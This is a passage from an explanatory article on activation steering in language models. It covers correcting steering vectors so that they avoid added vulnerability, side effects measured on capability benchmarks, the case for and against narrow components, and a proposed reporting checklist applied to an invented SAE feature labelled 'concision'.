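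With the new vectors, attacks on both Qwen models succeeded less often than without any steering. Removing a purely harmful part should only return the success rate to its unsteered level, so the new vectors must also push towards refusal. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number is the push towards the trait, the second is the push towards refusal, *v* = (3, −1) and *r* = (0.6, −0.8). Then *r* · *v* = 2.6, and removing the component of *v* along *r* gives *v*\* = (1.44, 1.08). Rescaled to the length of *v*, this is about (2.5, 1.9), which keeps 84 per cent of the push towards the trait but now pushes towards refusal instead of away from it. The result still shows that the trait and the vulnerability can be separated, but "correcting" describes the procedure better than "cleaning".

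The constraints were essential. For the corrigibility vector in Llama, the original vector raised the trait by 1.68 points on a ten-point scale, and the corrected one raised it by 1.75. Without the constraint on the intended effect, the trait fell 1.34 points below its unsteered level. Without either constraint, it fell 4.15 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points. A method can easily reduce side effects by destroying the main effect, so any report of success should include measurements of both. Even the full method sometimes increased refusals of borderline but harmless requests, by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vector.

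Side effects can also come from the way someone applies a vector. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, kept the steering direction fixed and changed the operation. They scale the activation *h* to length 1 and look for a new activation *x*, also of length 1, that has a chosen alignment with the steering direction and the least collateral damage:

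damage = (*x* − *h*)ᵀ Σ (*x* − *h*).

The matrix Σ records how strongly ordinary activations extend in each direction. If their mean square is 4 along direction A and 1 along direction B, a shift of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 1.0 along A and 0.25 along B, so the method favors shifts along B. This assumes that the model uses A more, and that changing it will disrupt more of the model's behavior.

The experimenters steered four models towards complying with harmful requests and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. When steering was equally successful, accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher than with plain addition of the vector. But a simpler method, which rotates the activation towards the steering direction and ignores Σ, had nearly the same average accuracy, within 0.33 percentage points on every model. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's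 length fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between damage and accuracy on one model. That comparison includes different steering strengths, so anything that grows with strength would correlate with falling accuracy. Their tests cover only capability, which Siu and colleagues found steering disturbs least, so the method's effect on tone, honesty or sycophancy is still unknown.

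Some side effects are part of the concept. For example, any vector that makes answers shorter must reduce the number of words. Others, such as the vulnerability, can be removed. Effects such as the loss of apparent expertise are less clear, and the only way to find out whether they are part of the concept is to build a second vector or correct the existing one.

### The case against narrowness

Narrowness can be a disadvantage. Sunitinib bound 57 per cent of the kinases in the 2008 data set, and doctors use it against kidney cancer partly because it blocks several of the receptors that help tumours to grow blood vessels. A drug with one target can fail when a tumour starts to grow through a pathway the drug doesn't block.

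Networks don't seem to need narrowly selective neurons to perform well. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that penalised or rewarded class selectivity. Penalising it raised one network's accuracy by over 2 per cent, and in another it cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

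Leavitt and Morcos's result is good evidence against assuming that a capable network must consist of narrow units, but it doesn't show that narrow components are useless to people who study or control networks. They measured what individual neurons respond to, and a network of unselective neurons can still contain selective directions, which researchers use SAEs to find.

Narrow components matter more for explaining a network than for making it work. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* illustrates this with the word "Socrates" in a logical argument. Learning that the word influenced the output doesn't show whether the model used the name, the grammatical subject or the capital letter. A feature that mixes several concepts creates the same ambiguity. The problem was slightly worse among the features that contribute most activation, where it matters most. Across more than 600 SAEs, a language model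 given the labels of these features put three passages in the right order 61.8 per cent of the time, against 64.1 per cent with those of the other features. Guessing would give 17 per cent. The difference was not significant in two of the seven SAE designs.

When a component is used to control a model, narrowness is valuable because it reduces the risk of side effects the panel didn't test for. A component that changes many of the tested behaviours probably changes many untested ones too, which matters more when a mistake would be serious. If a broad vector's effects are all known and welcome, its breadth does no harm. Someone who wants a "professional tone", for example, may prefer a vector that changes politeness, formality and slang together.

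### A proposed reporting checklist

The checklist below is a proposal, not an established standard. The right-hand column applies it to an invented SAE feature labelled "concision".

| Report | Invented feature |
|---|---|
| The component and its source | Feature 7,204 of 16,384, layer 12. It splits in two in a dictionary of 65,536 and recurs after retraining. |
| The claim, written out beforehand | Responds mostly to requests for short answers. Changes concision and little else, meaning no harms and at most two other behaviours. |
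| Share of activation on the concept | 93% in chats and 84% in emails, but 41% among the weakest quarter of activations |
| Cases it misses | 30% of requests for short answers, mostly "in one word" |
| Operation and setting | Direction added at every token, strength 4, in chat. The coherence limit is 6. |
| On-target effect and controls | +0.8 points (90% interval 0.7 to 0.9). None of 99 random SAE features matches it. |
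| Panel and margin | 10 near relatives, 10 harms and 40 sampled behaviours, with a margin of 0.1 points |
| Behaviours changed | 3 near relatives, no harms, 1 sampled behaviour. The strongest change is −0.3 for apparent expertise. |
| Behaviours undecided | 2 near relatives, 1 harm (complying with dangerous requests), 3 sampled behaviours |
| Whether side effects are separable | A vector from other data, equally concise, lowers apparent expertise by only 0.05 |
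| What nobody tested | Use as an agent, languages other than English |

The feature responds mostly to requests for short answers, but not only to them, because most of its weak activations are on other text. It also affects concision, since no random feature had as large an effect.

The claim of "little else" fails by the tester's own definition, because four other behaviours changed and the limit was two. One of the 40 sampled behaviours changed, so as many as 11 per cent of the behaviours on the full list could change, or 21 per cent if all three undecided ones turn out to be changes. The undecided harm needs testing on more prompts before anyone deploys the feature.

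An accurate label would be "responds mostly to requests for short answers; at strength 4 in chat, makes answers more concise and less expert". Someone who wants only the concision should start with the other vector, which avoids most of the loss of expertise, and run the full panel on it.
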